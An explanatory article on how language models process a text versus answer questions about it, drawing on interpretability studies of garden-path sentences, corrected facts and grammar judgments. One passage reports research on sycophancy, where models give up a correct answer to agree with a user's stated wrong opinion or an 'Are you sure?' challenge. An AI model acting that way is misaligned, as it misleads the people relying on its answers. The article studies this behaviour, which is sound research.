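# How language models read a text and how they later answer questions about it: where the two come apart

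## How a language model reads a text and answers a question about it

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. When the model is given the sentence *While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods* and then the question *Did the man hunt the deer?*, it first turns the sentence into internal representations. These are long lists of numbers that carry information about the words and how they fit together. The model then produces an answer, one word or piece of a word at a time. The first stage can loosely be called reading and the second answering.

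The example is a garden-path sentence, one whose beginning suggests a structure that its ending rules out. Up to *deer*, the man seems to be hunting the deer. But *ran* needs a subject, and *the deer* is the only candidate. Read correctly, the sentence doesn't specify what the man hunted. *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (Ding, 2026) reports that language models, like human readers, still often answer yes when asked whether the man hunted the deer.

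A model may wrongly answer *yes* because it misread the sentence, but it may also correctly represent that the deer did the running and still base its answer on the general association between men, hunting and deer, for example. Reading and answering diverge whenever the answer doesn't reflect what the model's representations of the text contain. This can happen with correct answers too, since a model that tends to answer *no* would get this question right without parsing the sentence.

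### Tokens, layers and causal attention

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers (32 of them in Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model that many of the experiments use). In each layer, an attention step moves information between tokens, and a feedforward step then transforms each token's vector separately. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, chooses a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

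In the attention step the model derives three further vectors from each hidden state: a query, a key and a value. To update a token it compares that token's query with the keys of other tokens, and the better the match, the more of the other token's value it mixes in. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the standard formula:

softmax(QKᵀ / √d + M) V

Q, K and V stack the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, d is the length of a key, and softmax turns the match scores into weights that add up to one. The mask M adds minus infinity to the score wherever a token would attend to a later one, which makes that weight exactly zero. This is called causal attention, because each token can draw on earlier tokens but not on later ones. Models use it because they generate text from left to right, so later tokens do not exist yet, and the mask imposes the same condition during training.

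Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, express this consequence as h_t = f(x_1, …, x_t). The hidden state at position t depends only on the tokens up to t. In the example, the states at *the deer* depend only on *While the man hunted the deer*. They are identical to the states at the same words in *While the man hunted the deer it ran into the woods*, where the deer is the object. When *ran* arrives, the model computes new states there, which can record that the deer is a subject, but the states at *the deer* don't change. Because earlier states don't change, software for running models stores the keys and values of past tokens once and reuses them for every new token.

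A question that comes after the text therefore cannot change how the model read the text. The text states, which are the hidden states at the tokens of the text itself, are all final by the time *Did* enters. The question can still shape the answer states, which are the hidden states at the end of the question and in the answer, from which the model produces its reply. A person can reread the sentence with the question in mind, but a model can do so only if the text occurs a second time. *PARTREP* (2026) describes the remedy of entering the whole prompt twice, which gives every token a later copy that can attend to everything in the original.

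Most language models work strictly from left to right, but some do not. In older models such as BERT, tokens attend in both directions. Ok and Lee also tested Dream, which refines blocks of text together and lets the tokens within a block attend to one another.

### Three sources of an answer

An answer can draw on the text states, on new computation in the answer states, or on the weights. The weights are the parameters fixed by training. They store what the model learned from its training texts, and this information is present whatever the input is. Information in the text is in context, meaning that it is present in the current input.

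Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced a clear case of models reusing text states. The models read short stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink. At the token for each drink, the model stores the drink together with a kind of address that identifies its character and container by their order of mention. When a question about one character arrives, the model builds a matching pointer in the answer state, and attention uses the match to fetch the drink. Prakash and colleagues suggest that training would favour this arrangement because the question comes after the story, so storing retrievable facts is more efficient than working out every possible answer in advance.

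By contrast, Llama-3-8B can do mental arithmetic without storing a subtotal as it reads. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) asked it to add three numbers with no written working. In nearly the first half of the layers, they replaced the hidden states with averages over many other problems, which erased everything a token's state held about the other numbers. They then let the last token read the earlier ones in only two layers. The modified model still solved 99.5% of the additions that the intact model had solved, so the last token can do all the adding by itself. Intact models may still compute early, however. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) examined small chained equations and found that the states before the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before an answer, already combined the two numbers of an equation to a degree that copies of the numbers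 could not explain.

Ok and Lee measured how well models can answer from their weights when the text contributes almost nothing. They gave 21 models four-option reading questions, placing the question and options before the passage. The models scored about 55%, more than twice the chance rate and nearly the same as with the passage removed.

Causal attention makes the text states available to the answer states, but nothing in the architecture forces the model to use them. The attention weight on any given text state can be close to zero, and training rewards a correct next token however the model computes it. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) illustrates the choice with two small algorithms that in principle produce the same outputs. The task at each position is to multiply each of the ten preceding inputs by ten, take the sine of each result,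 and output the sum of the sines. One algorithm computes each input's sine when the input arrives, though the sine is of no use at that position, and later adds up the ten stored values. The other stores nothing and computes all ten sines when it needs the sum.

A small network under ordinary training learned to store the sines for later predictions. When Wu and colleagues blocked the part of the training signal that runs from later predictions back to earlier states, the network did no better than one that always outputs zero. They found little storage of this kind in real language models the size of GPT-2. The information that later tokens could use was mostly a by-product of predicting the next word, although storage specifically for later tokens grew with model size.

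Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, split the training signal further. Information can enter a hidden state because it helps predict the next token, because later tokens attend to it, or because the same weights run at every position and the information is useful at another one. Information that the next token does not need can enter only in the last two ways. In a model trained on the board game Othello, the direct signal from next-token prediction strengthened the representation of squares that affect the next legal moves, but did not reliably strengthen that of other squares. Whether the hidden states formed while reading a text hold what a later question requires therefore depends on what was useful in training.

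### How researchers look inside

The simplest method is to ask the model questions and score its answers. This works on any model, including commercial ones whose internals researchers can't inspect, but a wrong answer may mean the model can't handle questions at all. In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, Hanna and Mueller (2024) gave Pythia-70m, a very small model, items such as *Boxes are brown. What color are boxes?* with two options. The model scored 50%, the same as guessing.

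Comparing the probabilities of possible next tokens tests how a model reads a sentence without asking it a question. If the text so far is *After the politician signed the bill*, a comma fits the reading in which he signed the bill, and *was* fits the reading in which the bill begins a new clause. Hanna and Mueller compared the probabilities that a model gave to these two tokens. Pythia-70m, which could not answer questions, gave the comma a clearly higher probability. This comparison is narrow because *was* is only one of many words that could continue the new clause. Many studies instead report surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's probability, which is high when the model gave the word a low probability.

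A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property of the input from a model's hidden states. Ding, for instance, trained one to predict whether a noun phrase was a subject or an object from the phrase's hidden states. Although the training examples had no comma before the noun phrase, the probe classified phrases after a comma with 96% to 99% accuracy, so it had not merely learned to detect punctuation. Such controls matter because a probe can learn to do the task itself using other information in the states, and researchers dispute how much a probe's success proves.

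A probe detects only the property it was trained for, whereas a sparse autoencoder is used to look for interpretable components that haven't been specified in advance. This second network converts a hidden state x into a long list f in which nearly all entries are zero, f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e), and then rebuilds x from f. (The W's and b's are learned, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero.) Each entry of f is called a feature, and researchers can often identify what it responds to. Hanna and Mueller found features in Pythia-70m for the subjects of clauses and for object nouns. They then measured how much setting a feature to zero changed the model's preference between the comma and *was*. The features with large effects and the links between them form a circuit, the set of components that together cause a behaviour. Hanna and Mueller made the model prefer *was* by turning subject features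 up, turning object features off and changing features that mark the ends of clauses. However, their circuit was incomplete. It scored 3.48 on a scale where one means that the circuit reproduces the whole model's behaviour.

Activation patching tests causes directly. The researcher runs the model on two inputs, copies some hidden states from one run into the other, and observes how the output changes. Prakash and colleagues used one story in which the first drink is beer and the second, the correct answer, is coffee, and another in which the correct answer, tea, comes first. When they copied the answer state from the tea story into the coffee story at a late layer, the model answered *tea*, because that state already contained the drink itself. When they copied it at a middle layer, the model answered *beer*, which is wrong for both stories. The state at that layer contained a pointer to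 the first drink, which in the coffee story is beer. A related technique blocks attention between chosen tokens. In *Instructions shape Production of Language, not Processing*, Waldis, Choshen and colleagues (2026) placed an instruction before a text. Accuracy fell by 4 percentage points when they blocked the text from attending to the instruction, and by 58 when they blocked all later tokens, including those of the answer.

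### Decodable, used, and three ways to fail

Probes test whether information is decodable, meaning it can be recovered from hidden states, while patching tests whether it is used, meaning it plays a causal part in the output. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) divides the used information, I(V; Y), by the available information, I(V; H), to get the share that reaches the output. Here V is the correct value, H is the hidden state, Y is the model's choice, and I(·;·) is mutual information, a measure of how far one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Waldis and colleagues found the same split between decodable and used information across five yes-or-no tasks. The amount of information in the text states about the right judgment was almost unrelated to how well the models answered (a rank correlation of −0.15), whereas for the answer states the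 correlation was 0.62.

Suppose a model says *yes*, the man hunted the deer. One possible reason is that no hidden state ever encoded the deer as the subject of *ran*, in which case no rewording of the question can bring that information out. This is hard to prove, because a better probe might find what a weaker one missed. Ok and Lee's reversed prompts are an exception. When the options come before the passage, the options' hidden states contain no information about it, because the attention mask prevents them from drawing on later text.

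Alternatively, the states at *ran* may have recorded the correct structure, but the answer states did not use it. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) call such information inert in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*. They produced it by giving models sequences of words that traced a random path over a hidden grid, with each word standing for one square. Once the models had read enough of the path, the text states mirrored the layout of the grid. The models then saw examples of a rule such as "two squares down" and had to apply it to a new word. On the smallest grid their accuracy was about 40%, while some models passed 75% when the prompt listed each word's coordinates. The layout was also fainter in the states of the same words when they recurred in the examples, which suggests that the models had not carried it forward from the path.

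The model may also consult the right information but have something else outweigh it. A probe cannot always distinguish this from failing to use the information at all. Karim and colleagues had Qwen2.5-3B read two assignments, such as *apple* to one key and *banana* to another, and then asked for the first. On trials where the model gave a wrong value, a probe on the final answer state recovered the right one 74% of the time, against 2% by chance. The right value had reached the answer state but did not determine the output. *Legible Failures* (2026) calls errors of this kind "legible failures". Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, attribute such errors to the last step, where another token scores higher than the right one. When they raised the support for the right answer to the level typical of successful trials, it became the top-scoring token in the majority of failures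 in most of their models.

Overriding is easiest to study when a user pushes a model towards a wrong answer, but the evidence from such cases is mixed. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) compared, layer by layer, trials in which a model resisted the user's wrong opinion with trials in which it gave way. In two of three models, the difference peaked before the final layer and then shrank. The paper interprets this as a sign that the correct answer forms and is then overridden. The difference did not shrink in the largest model, Llama-3.1-70B. By contrast, *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) found that once the user has stated an opinion, models never develop a strong preference for the correct answer.

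*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) partly explains the conflict by identifying two mechanisms behind the same outward behaviour. If the user writes "I believe the answer is (B)", Llama-3.1-8B registers the opinion in the answer state from about layer 12. It retrieves an answer only from layer 17 onward, and then retrieves B instead of the correct option. If the user only asks "Are you sure?", a different set of attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention step, suppresses the correct answer the model had already given and promotes another.

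## Garden-path sentences and the questions asked about them

### What readers keep of a rejected analysis

Psychologists noticed that people answer questions about garden-path sentences incorrectly long before anyone put the same questions to a language model. In *Thematic Roles Assigned along the Garden Path Linger*, Christianson, Hollingworth and colleagues (2001) had students read sentences such as *While Bill hunted the deer ran into the woods* and then answer *Did Bill hunt the deer?* They found that readers often repair such a sentence only partly. These readers understand that the deer ran, as the sentence requires, but still believe with some confidence that Bill hunted it. Most researchers at the time had assumed that a reader either repairs the sentence completely or fails to make sense of it.

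A yes answer does not prove that the reader kept the first analysis of the sentence, because someone who reads about a man hunting and a deer might reasonably guess that he is hunting the deer. Christianson and colleagues therefore tested whether readers said yes more often than this guess would explain. Their control sentence, *While Bill hunted the pheasant the deer ran into the woods*, gives *hunted* a different object, so the deer can't be its object. They also lengthened the ambiguous stretch to *the deer that was brown and graceful*, which keeps the reader on the wrong structure for longer without making the hunt any more likely. In another version the deer paced in a zoo, where nobody would be hunting it. Readers kept the wrong interpretation more often when the ambiguous stretch was long and when the interpretation was plausible. The pheasant control isn't perfect, since a reader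 who knows what Bill hunted has less reason to guess that he also hunted the deer. Later experiments in the series used other controls, such as a comma or a different order of clauses.

The strict answer to the hunting question is "not necessarily", but verbs like *dress* allow a cleaner test. *Garden-path sentences and the diversity of their (mis)representations* explains that in *While Anna dressed the baby played in the crib*, the verb can take the baby as its object or mean that Anna dressed herself. The end of the sentence leaves only the second meaning, so the answer to *Did Anna dress the baby?* is no. Christianson and colleagues used verbs of this kind in their last two experiments and again found that the wrong reading lingered.

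A reader could end up with a leftover reading either by never finishing the correct structure or by building it and failing to erase the old one. Slattery, Sturt and colleagues (2013), in *Lingering misinterpretations of garden path sentences arise from competing syntactic representations*, separated these possibilities by tracking eye movements. One of their sentences began *After the bank manager telephoned David's father grew worried and gave himself …*. The word *himself* can refer to the father only if the reader has made the father the subject of *grew* and *gave*. If the sentence has *David's mother* instead, a reader with the correct structure should slow down at *himself*, and readers did, even after a garden path. In a second experiment, the old reading interfered with a following sentence that assumed the correct one. Slattery and colleagues conclude that readers build the right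 structure but keep remnants of the wrong one.

Some wrong answers may arise simply because garden-path sentences are hard to understand. *Good enough processing*, a review of twenty years of this research, describes an experiment with additional questions about misreadings that no parse of the sentence supports. Errors on these questions also rose after garden-path sentences.

### How models answer the same questions

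Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), in *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled*, gave people and language models the same sentences and questions. People answered the easy question, *Did the deer run into the woods?*, correctly 95.4% of the time. On questions about the misreading, where *no* counted as the correct answer, they scored 37.0%, averaged over garden-path sentences and controls. The best model, OpenAI's o1-preview, scored 78%. People and the stronger models all did worse when the order of the clauses created a garden path, when the noun was a plausible object (the man hunting a deer rather than a child), and when the verb was like *hunt* rather than like *wash*. Plausibility affected people's accuracy more than sentence structure did.

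Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), in *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures*, extended the test to 31 models and four types of garden path. GPT-5, at low reasoning effort, averaged 46.8% on the garden paths. It scored 93.7% on three other kinds of difficult sentence, among them *The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat*. Each garden path had a control sentence that avoids the ambiguity, and GPT-5's scores on the pairs differ a good deal by type:

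| Garden path and question | Control | GPT-5, garden path | GPT-5, control |
|---|---|---|---|
| *While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods.* Did the man hunt the deer? | *The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted.* | 32% | 27% |
| *The policeman saw the lights were off.* Did the policeman see the lights? | *… saw that the lights were off.* | 45% | 53% |
| *The complex houses married soldiers.* Are there complex houses? | *The complex housed married soldiers.* | 45% | 80% |
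| *The chef hired last month worked overtime.* Did the chef hire someone? | *The chef which was hired last month …* | 65% | 98% |

In the hunting sentences, GPT-5 does slightly worse on the control, which has no garden path. People did only slightly better on the controls (19%) than on the garden paths (13%). Most of the yes answers to this question, from people and from GPT-5, could therefore come from guessing that a hunter hunts the deer nearby. The chef sentence is better evidence of a lingering misreading, because GPT-5 rarely makes the mistake once *which was* removes the ambiguity. Sentences with verbs like *wash* are also better evidence, because the garden path lowered accuracy more with these verbs than with verbs like *hunt*, both for people and for many models.

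With written reasoning at high effort, GPT-5's accuracy on the hunting sentences rose by 55 percentage points, to 87%, and its accuracy on the other three types rose by 29 to 47 points. Part of the gain may come from being stricter about what the sentence states, rather than from parsing it better. Several smaller models did worse when they reasoned first. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the hunting sentences, for example, fell by 27 points.

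A paraphrasing task leaves less room for guessing. Amouyal and colleagues asked models to split each sentence in two. The correct result for the deer sentence is *The man hunted. The deer ran into the woods.* Nearly all the models were more than 90% correct when the clauses came in the easy order, and every model did worse on garden paths, so the garden path itself causes some misunderstanding. The probability a model gave to the right answer about a sentence only moderately predicted whether it would paraphrase that sentence correctly. The average score was 0.70, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction. The two tasks seem to share some source of error, but we can't identify it from the scores alone.

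### Features for two readings at once

Hanna and Mueller looked for the source inside two small models, Pythia-70m (about 70 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2b (about 2.6 billion). They used 72 sentences, 24 of each of three types. In the opening-clause type (NP/Z in the literature), such as *After the politician signed the bill was …*, *the bill* looks like the object of *signed* but is the subject of a new clause. In the missing-*that* type (NP/S), such as *The guitarist knew the song was …*, *the song* looks like the object of *knew* but is also the subject of a new clause. In the reduced-relative type (MV/RR), such as *The boy fed the chicken smiled*, *fed* looks like the main verb but belongs to a shortened relative clause. The sentence means that the boy who was fed the chicken smiled.

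In the first part of the study, Hanna and Mueller stopped the text before the ambiguity was resolved, at *the bill* or *the song*, and compared the probability the models gave to *was* with that of a comma or, for the other two types, a full stop. To check that this comparison tracks structure, they changed the verb. *Rejected* needs an object, so *the politician rejected the bill* allows only the garden-path reading, while *arrived* cannot take one. Each time, the probabilities shifted toward the reading the verb allowed. With the ambiguous verbs, both models favoured the garden-path reading for the opening-clause type but not for the missing-*that* type, which people also find easier. Hanna and Mueller left out the reduced relatives after this because Pythia gave both continuations low probabilities.

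They then looked for the features behind the preference. Setting tens of thousands of features to zero one at a time would be slow, so Hanna and Mueller estimated each feature's effect instead:

effect ≈ a · ∂m/∂a

Here a is the feature's activation, m is the difference between the probabilities of the two continuations, and ∂m/∂a is how quickly m changes as a changes. They averaged this slope over several points between zero and a, because the slope at one point can mislead.

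In Pythia, 65 features passed the threshold for the opening-clause type and 155 for the missing-*that* type. Most were simple word detectors in the lowest layers. One of them responds only to the word *the* and influenced the result, though it has no obvious bearing on either reading. Features for grammatical structure appeared in higher layers. One responds where a subordinate clause could end, another to the subjects of clauses that follow verbs like *know*, and a third to objects and nouns after prepositions.

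To test whether the model uses these features, Hanna and Mueller changed them at specific words. Changes that favoured treating the final noun as a subject made Pythia prefer *was* in the opening-clause type, and changes that favoured treating it as an object made Pythia prefer the object reading in the missing-*that* type. Changing an equal number of random features had no effect, and the results held on a larger set of almost 16,000 sentences. Gemma's preferences also reversed, but in the missing-*that* type both continuations had very low probabilities (0.4% for the full stop and almost zero for *was*). Hanna and Mueller acknowledge that the change may therefore have pushed the model towards other words.

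The features for the two readings were often active at the same time. In the ambiguous sentences, more than half of Pythia's features for each reading were active. A probe trained on parsed sentences to estimate whether the noun was the verb's object also gave moderate probability to both possibilities in every layer except the last, where it worked poorly. The probe is weaker evidence than the features because it gave some probability to a reading even when the verb had ruled that reading out.

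If models keep both readings open, the word that ends the ambiguity should surprise them less than it surprises people. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (2026) tests this explanation. GPT-2's surprisal at that word is about 4 bits higher in one common type of garden-path sentence than in an unambiguous version. But if surprisal predicts reading time here as it does in ordinary text, this difference is too small to account for how much people slow down.

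### From the next word to the question

Once the sentence is complete, a model could reach the correct reading in two ways. Hanna and Mueller call it repair if, from the disambiguating word onward, the model relies on the structural features it computed earlier, keeping some and discarding others. They call it reanalysis if the model sets those features aside and works from neutral information, such as the words and their parts of speech, possibly computing new structural features along the way. Both terms come from theories of human parsing.

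The test used yes-or-no questions. For *The boy fed the chicken smiled*, the model had to answer yes to *Did the boy smile?* and no to *Did the boy feed the chicken?* Each sentence had one question of each kind, so a model that always gave the same answer would score 50%. Pythia did this, so only Gemma's results were useful. Gemma scored 83.3% on the missing-*that* type and 70.9% on the opening-clause type.

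Hanna and Mueller then repeated the search for influential features, this time measuring their effect on the difference between the probabilities of *Yes* and *No*. They compared the resulting circuits with the next-word circuits by dividing the number of shared features by the number that appeared in either circuit. The overlap was 0% for the missing-*that* type and 0.2% for the opening-clause type. The strongest features in the question circuits were unrelated to either reading of the sentence. Many simply promoted one of the two answers, and those that promoted *Yes* tended to respond to phrases such as "Certainly" and "Of course". Hanna and Mueller conclude that Gemma does not repair its earlier analysis when it answers. It also doesn't seem to reanalyse the sentence as a person would, since the new features were not about structure.

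The overlap figure is weaker evidence than it seems because the two circuits explain different outputs. A feature that makes *was* more likely need not make *Yes* more likely, and features close to the output mostly promote particular words. Some of the mismatch would therefore arise even in a model that used the sentence structure for both tasks. It is unclear how much overlap to expect from such a model, but one comparison suggests that the method can detect shared features. In two of Pythia's upper layers, between 35% and 45% of the next-word circuit's features were also among those that mattered most to Hanna and Mueller's parsing probe. But that comparison used the same unfinished sentences and two measures of the same structural choice, which made agreement more likely.

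The next-word circuits also leave out most of what Gemma does. The standard check, called faithfulness, compares the circuit alone with the whole model:

F = average of [m(circuit) − m(∅)] / [m(model) − m(∅)]

∅ is the model with all its features removed. Gemma's circuits scored 0.07 for the missing-*that* type and 0.23 for the opening-clause type, meaning they reproduced 7% and 23% of the model's preference. A score near one would have required more than a thousand features, too many to label by hand. The features left out of the circuits could include some that serve both tasks.

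In a separate experiment that does not depend on overlap, Hanna and Mueller changed Gemma's next-word features while it answered the questions, and accuracy moved little. Removing the ten strongest features for the correct reading, or the ten strongest against it, left the missing-*that* score at 83.3% in nearly every case. The largest changes were on the opening-clause questions, when the features removed were ones found with the reduced relatives. Removing those that favoured the correct reading lowered accuracy from 70.9% to 60.4%, and removing those that favoured the garden path raised it to 79.2%. Both changes are in the direction expected of a model that uses sentence structure, but there were only 48 questions of this type, so the drop amounts to five answers.

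The features that most clearly affect Gemma's next word in an unfinished garden-path sentence have little influence on its answers to questions about the finished sentence. Those answers may still depend on the sentence's structure. Gemma scored well above 50%, so something in the sentence and the question guided it, and Hanna and Mueller say they can't rule out a reanalysis circuit that their method missed. They also have no evidence about larger models, which may answer such questions differently.

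### The rejected analysis in later text

Ding studied the problem using priming instead of questions. Priming makes people more likely to use a sentence structure they have just read or heard. In an earlier human experiment, whose design Ding follows, participants read a sentence and then completed a fragment such as *While the nurse washed*. They gave the verb an object in 33.6% of cases after a garden-path sentence, and in 29.1% after the same sentence with a comma that prevented the misreading. The rejected structure had apparently primed their completions. Ding tested whether the same happens in 24 open models with 124 million to 70 billion parameters.

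Each model first read one sentence, the prime, and then the start of another with different content words. The measure was how much more likely the model found *While the nurse washed the baby,* than *While the nurse washed, the baby*. The two strings have the same words, but in the first the baby is the object of *washed*, and in the second it begins a new clause. Ding compared five kinds of prime:

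| Prime | Role of *the deer* |
|---|---|
| *While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods.* | seems to be an object, turns out to be a subject |
| *While the man hunted, the deer ran into the woods.* | subject from the start |
| *While the man slept the deer ran into the woods.* | subject, because *slept* cannot take an object |
| *While the man slept, the deer ran into the woods.* | subject from the start |
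| *While the man hunted the deer it ran into the woods.* | really an object |

Comparing the garden path only with its comma version would mix up two things, since a model that has just seen a missing comma may go on to leave out commas. Comparing it only with the *slept* version would mix the effect of the structure with that of the verb. Ding therefore combined four of the primes, where L is the logarithm of the odds in favour of the object reading in the later text:

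residue = (L_hunted − L_slept) − (L_hunted, comma − L_slept, comma)

The missing comma affects both terms in the first bracket, and the choice of verb affects both brackets, so these effects cancel. The remaining effect occurs only when the verb can take an object and no comma blocks that reading, which are the conditions for building the wrong analysis.

The residue was positive in all 22 models in this experiment and averaged 0.72 nats (units of natural logarithm), which roughly doubles the odds. The structure that the text had ruled out thus influenced later text 76% as much as it did in the sentence where the deer really is an object. The effect also appeared when Ding let 12 models write their own continuations. After the same corrections, the garden path raised the share of verbs with objects by 5 percentage points on average.

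Two further primes tested other explanations. *While the man hunted they ran into the woods* also lacks the comma, but *they* cannot be an object. The residue measured against this sentence was still 0.47 nats, so a habit of leaving out commas can't account for most of it. *While the man was hunted the deer ran into the woods* contains the words *hunted the deer*, but the deer cannot be an object. It produced only 12% of the residue in the median model, but 45% in Llama-3.1-70B and more than half in two Qwen models. In some of the stronger models, a good part of the effect may therefore come from those three words being adjacent, regardless of grammar.

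The garden path also left a trace of the correct analysis. The more surprising the disambiguating word was to a model, the less strongly the model predicted an object in a later garden path, as if it had adapted to this kind of sentence. Some models also produced garden paths themselves, in up to 29% of their continuations. The first verb in these sentences has no object, so simply counting objects hides the residue of the wrong analysis. In most of the Llama and Qwen models, the uncorrected comparison from the human experiment even gave the opposite result.

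Ding used activation patching to find where the residue comes from. Later text can draw on the states at *the deer*, which the model computed before the ambiguity ended, and on those at *ran into the woods*, which can contain the correct structure. Ding replaced the states at *the deer* with those from the comma version, where the deer is a subject from the start. This left 37% of the residue across nine models and about 1% in the two largest, Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, though the uncertainty for those two extends about 20 percentage points higher. Replacing the states at *ran into the woods* removed none of the residue on average.

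Replacing states could also do damage unrelated to sentence structure. To check for this, Ding replaced the states for *the deer* with states from a copy of the garden path that had *It was a quiet morning.* in front of it, where the deer still looked like an object. Between 70% and 111% of the residue remained, so the large drop in the main experiment must come mostly from removing the object analysis. When processing later text, the model was using the rejected analysis from the place where it first built it, although a corrected version was available a few words further on.

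### Statements that the text corrects

Something similar happens with plain facts. Ding gave nine models short texts such as *The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday.*, followed by *To confirm, the meeting is on*. In a control text, the first sentence was *The dinner is on Thursday*, so the model had seen the word *Thursday* but not as a claim about the meeting. Compared with the control, the earlier claim that the meeting was on Thursday raised the log-odds of *Thursday* against *Monday* by 0.6 to 2.3 nats in eight of the models and lowered them in the ninth, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The increase does not mean that the models usually answered *Thursday*.

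Ding blocked attention between parts of the text to trace how the old value influenced the answer. In six models, the influence disappeared only when none of the later words could attend to the old statement, so the value must have reached the answer through those words, including the correction itself. In the other three, Llama-3.1-70B and two Qwen2.5 models, the influence fell by about half or vanished once the answer itself could no longer attend to the statement, which resembles the garden-path result. In either case, a correction leaves the old statement available to influence the answer, whereas deleting the statement would not.

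### Why one study finds little reuse and the other a lot

Hanna and Mueller found that models barely use their earlier analysis of a sentence when they answer questions about it, while Ding found that models keep using it when they read later text. The most important difference between the studies is the task, but Ding also asked models whether the man hunted the deer. Like people, they answered yes more often after the garden path than after the same sentence with a comma, and more often still when the ambiguous stretch was long. But the sentences that drew the most yes answers were not the ones that left the largest residue. Among the ten models that could answer the control questions, the correlation between yes answers and residue ranged from −0.30 to 0.15. Both measures were reliable (0.77 to 0.98), so noise can't explain the lack of a relation. A model can therefore carry the rejected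 structure into the next sentence and base its yes or no on something else, such as how likely a man is to hunt a deer. This fits the features for *Yes* and *No* that Hanna and Mueller found in Gemma.

Patching can also detect more than a circuit can, because it replaces the entire hidden state, including whatever no feature captures. A circuit contains a limited number of features, each with a measurable effect of its own. In six of the seven models Ding tested, moving the noun phrase's states along the direction that separates objects from subjects removed less of the residue than replacing them completely. In four of the seven, it removed no more than moving them along random directions. The rejected analysis seems to be spread across the state, so changing a few object features could leave much of it intact.

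Model size explains less of the disagreement than one might expect. Both studies tested Gemma-2-2b, and its residue in Ding's was 0.65 nats, close to the average. So the same small model carried the rejected structure into later text and made little use of its next-word features when answering questions. Size may still affect where the residue is stored. Replacing the states at *the deer* left 65% of the residue in Pythia-1.4B and almost none in the two largest models, although Qwen3-8B-Base, at 71%, doesn't fit the trend. Ding did not replace states in Gemma-2-2b.

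The model computes a correct structure at the later words and keeps the incorrect one at the earlier words, so neither repair nor reanalysis describes this situation well. Which structure has an effect depends on what the model has to do next. Ding compares this with Slattery and colleagues' account of human readers, in which two analyses of the sentence compete. In a language model, the two analyses can be found at different positions in the text. Replacing the states at *the deer* and then asking *Did the man hunt the deer?* would show directly whether the old analysis contributes to the answer, but neither study reports that experiment.

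## Grammar: what a model's probabilities show and what it says when asked

Questions about grammar leave less room for guessing than the question about the man and the deer. Take these two sentences:

- *The keys to the cabinet are on the desk.*
- *The keys to the cabinet is on the desk.*

*The keys to the cabinet are here* is grammatical and *The keys to the cabinet is here* is not, because the verb must agree with *keys*, not the closer noun *cabinet*. Linguists call these sentences a minimal pair because they differ only in the feature that makes one grammatical and the other not. Researchers can compare the probabilities a model gives to the two sentences, or ask the model which one is grammatical. The results often differ, and researchers disagree about which method measures the model's grammatical competence.

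### Two measurements on one pair

The log-probability of a sentence is the sum of the logarithms of its tokens' probabilities, and subtracting one sentence's total from the other's gives the model's preference. In the notation of Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, this is

ΔDirect = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

where S₁ is the grammatical sentence. Both sentences begin with *The keys to the cabinet*, so that part cancels out and the difference comes from the verb and the words after it. A positive value counts as correct.

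The other method puts both sentences into a prompt, labels them 1 and 2, and asks which is grammatically correct. Models often favour one label whatever it stands for, so researchers ask twice, with the sentences in both orders, and average the results:

ΔMeta = ½ [log P("1" | p₁) − log P("2" | p₁) + log P("2" | p₂) − log P("1" | p₂)]

The grammatical sentence comes first in prompt p₁ and second in prompt p₂. A researcher can also ask the model "Is this sentence grammatical?" about each sentence separately and compare the answers.

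ΔDirect and ΔMeta can have opposite signs, as in this invented example. A model gives the sentence with *are* a log-probability of −30.0 and the sentence with *is* −32.3. ΔDirect is 2.3, so the correct sentence is about ten times as probable as the incorrect one. When asked to choose, the model answers "1" with a probability of 60% if the correct sentence comes first, and 70% if the incorrect one does. ΔMeta is then ½ [log(0.6/0.4) + log(0.3/0.7)], or about −0.22. The negative value means that the model leans towards the incorrect sentence when asked.

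### What asking adds to the task

In an early attempt to ask models about grammar, Dentella and colleagues found in 2023 that the models' judgments were close to chance and that they tended to answer yes, according to *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026). Some linguists took results like these as evidence that language models lack basic knowledge of language.

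Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, objected that a question about grammar tests both whether a model can distinguish the sentences and whether it can report the distinction when asked. They tested six models, three from the Flan-T5 family and three versions of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, on tasks that ranged from predicting a word to choosing the better of two sentences.

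Word prediction allows the most direct comparison because a model's probabilities are its predictions. After *The keys to the cabinet*, the model gives *are* some probability. Researchers can also quote those words in a prompt and ask which word is most likely to come next. A model that could report its own predictions perfectly would give *are* the same probability in both cases, but the models tested didn't. Across the tasks, direct probabilities were usually more accurate than prompting or similarly accurate, and the less a prompt resembled ordinary word prediction, the less its results matched the direct probabilities. Hu and Levy conclude that a wrong answer to a grammar question can't establish that a model lacks the grammatical rule.

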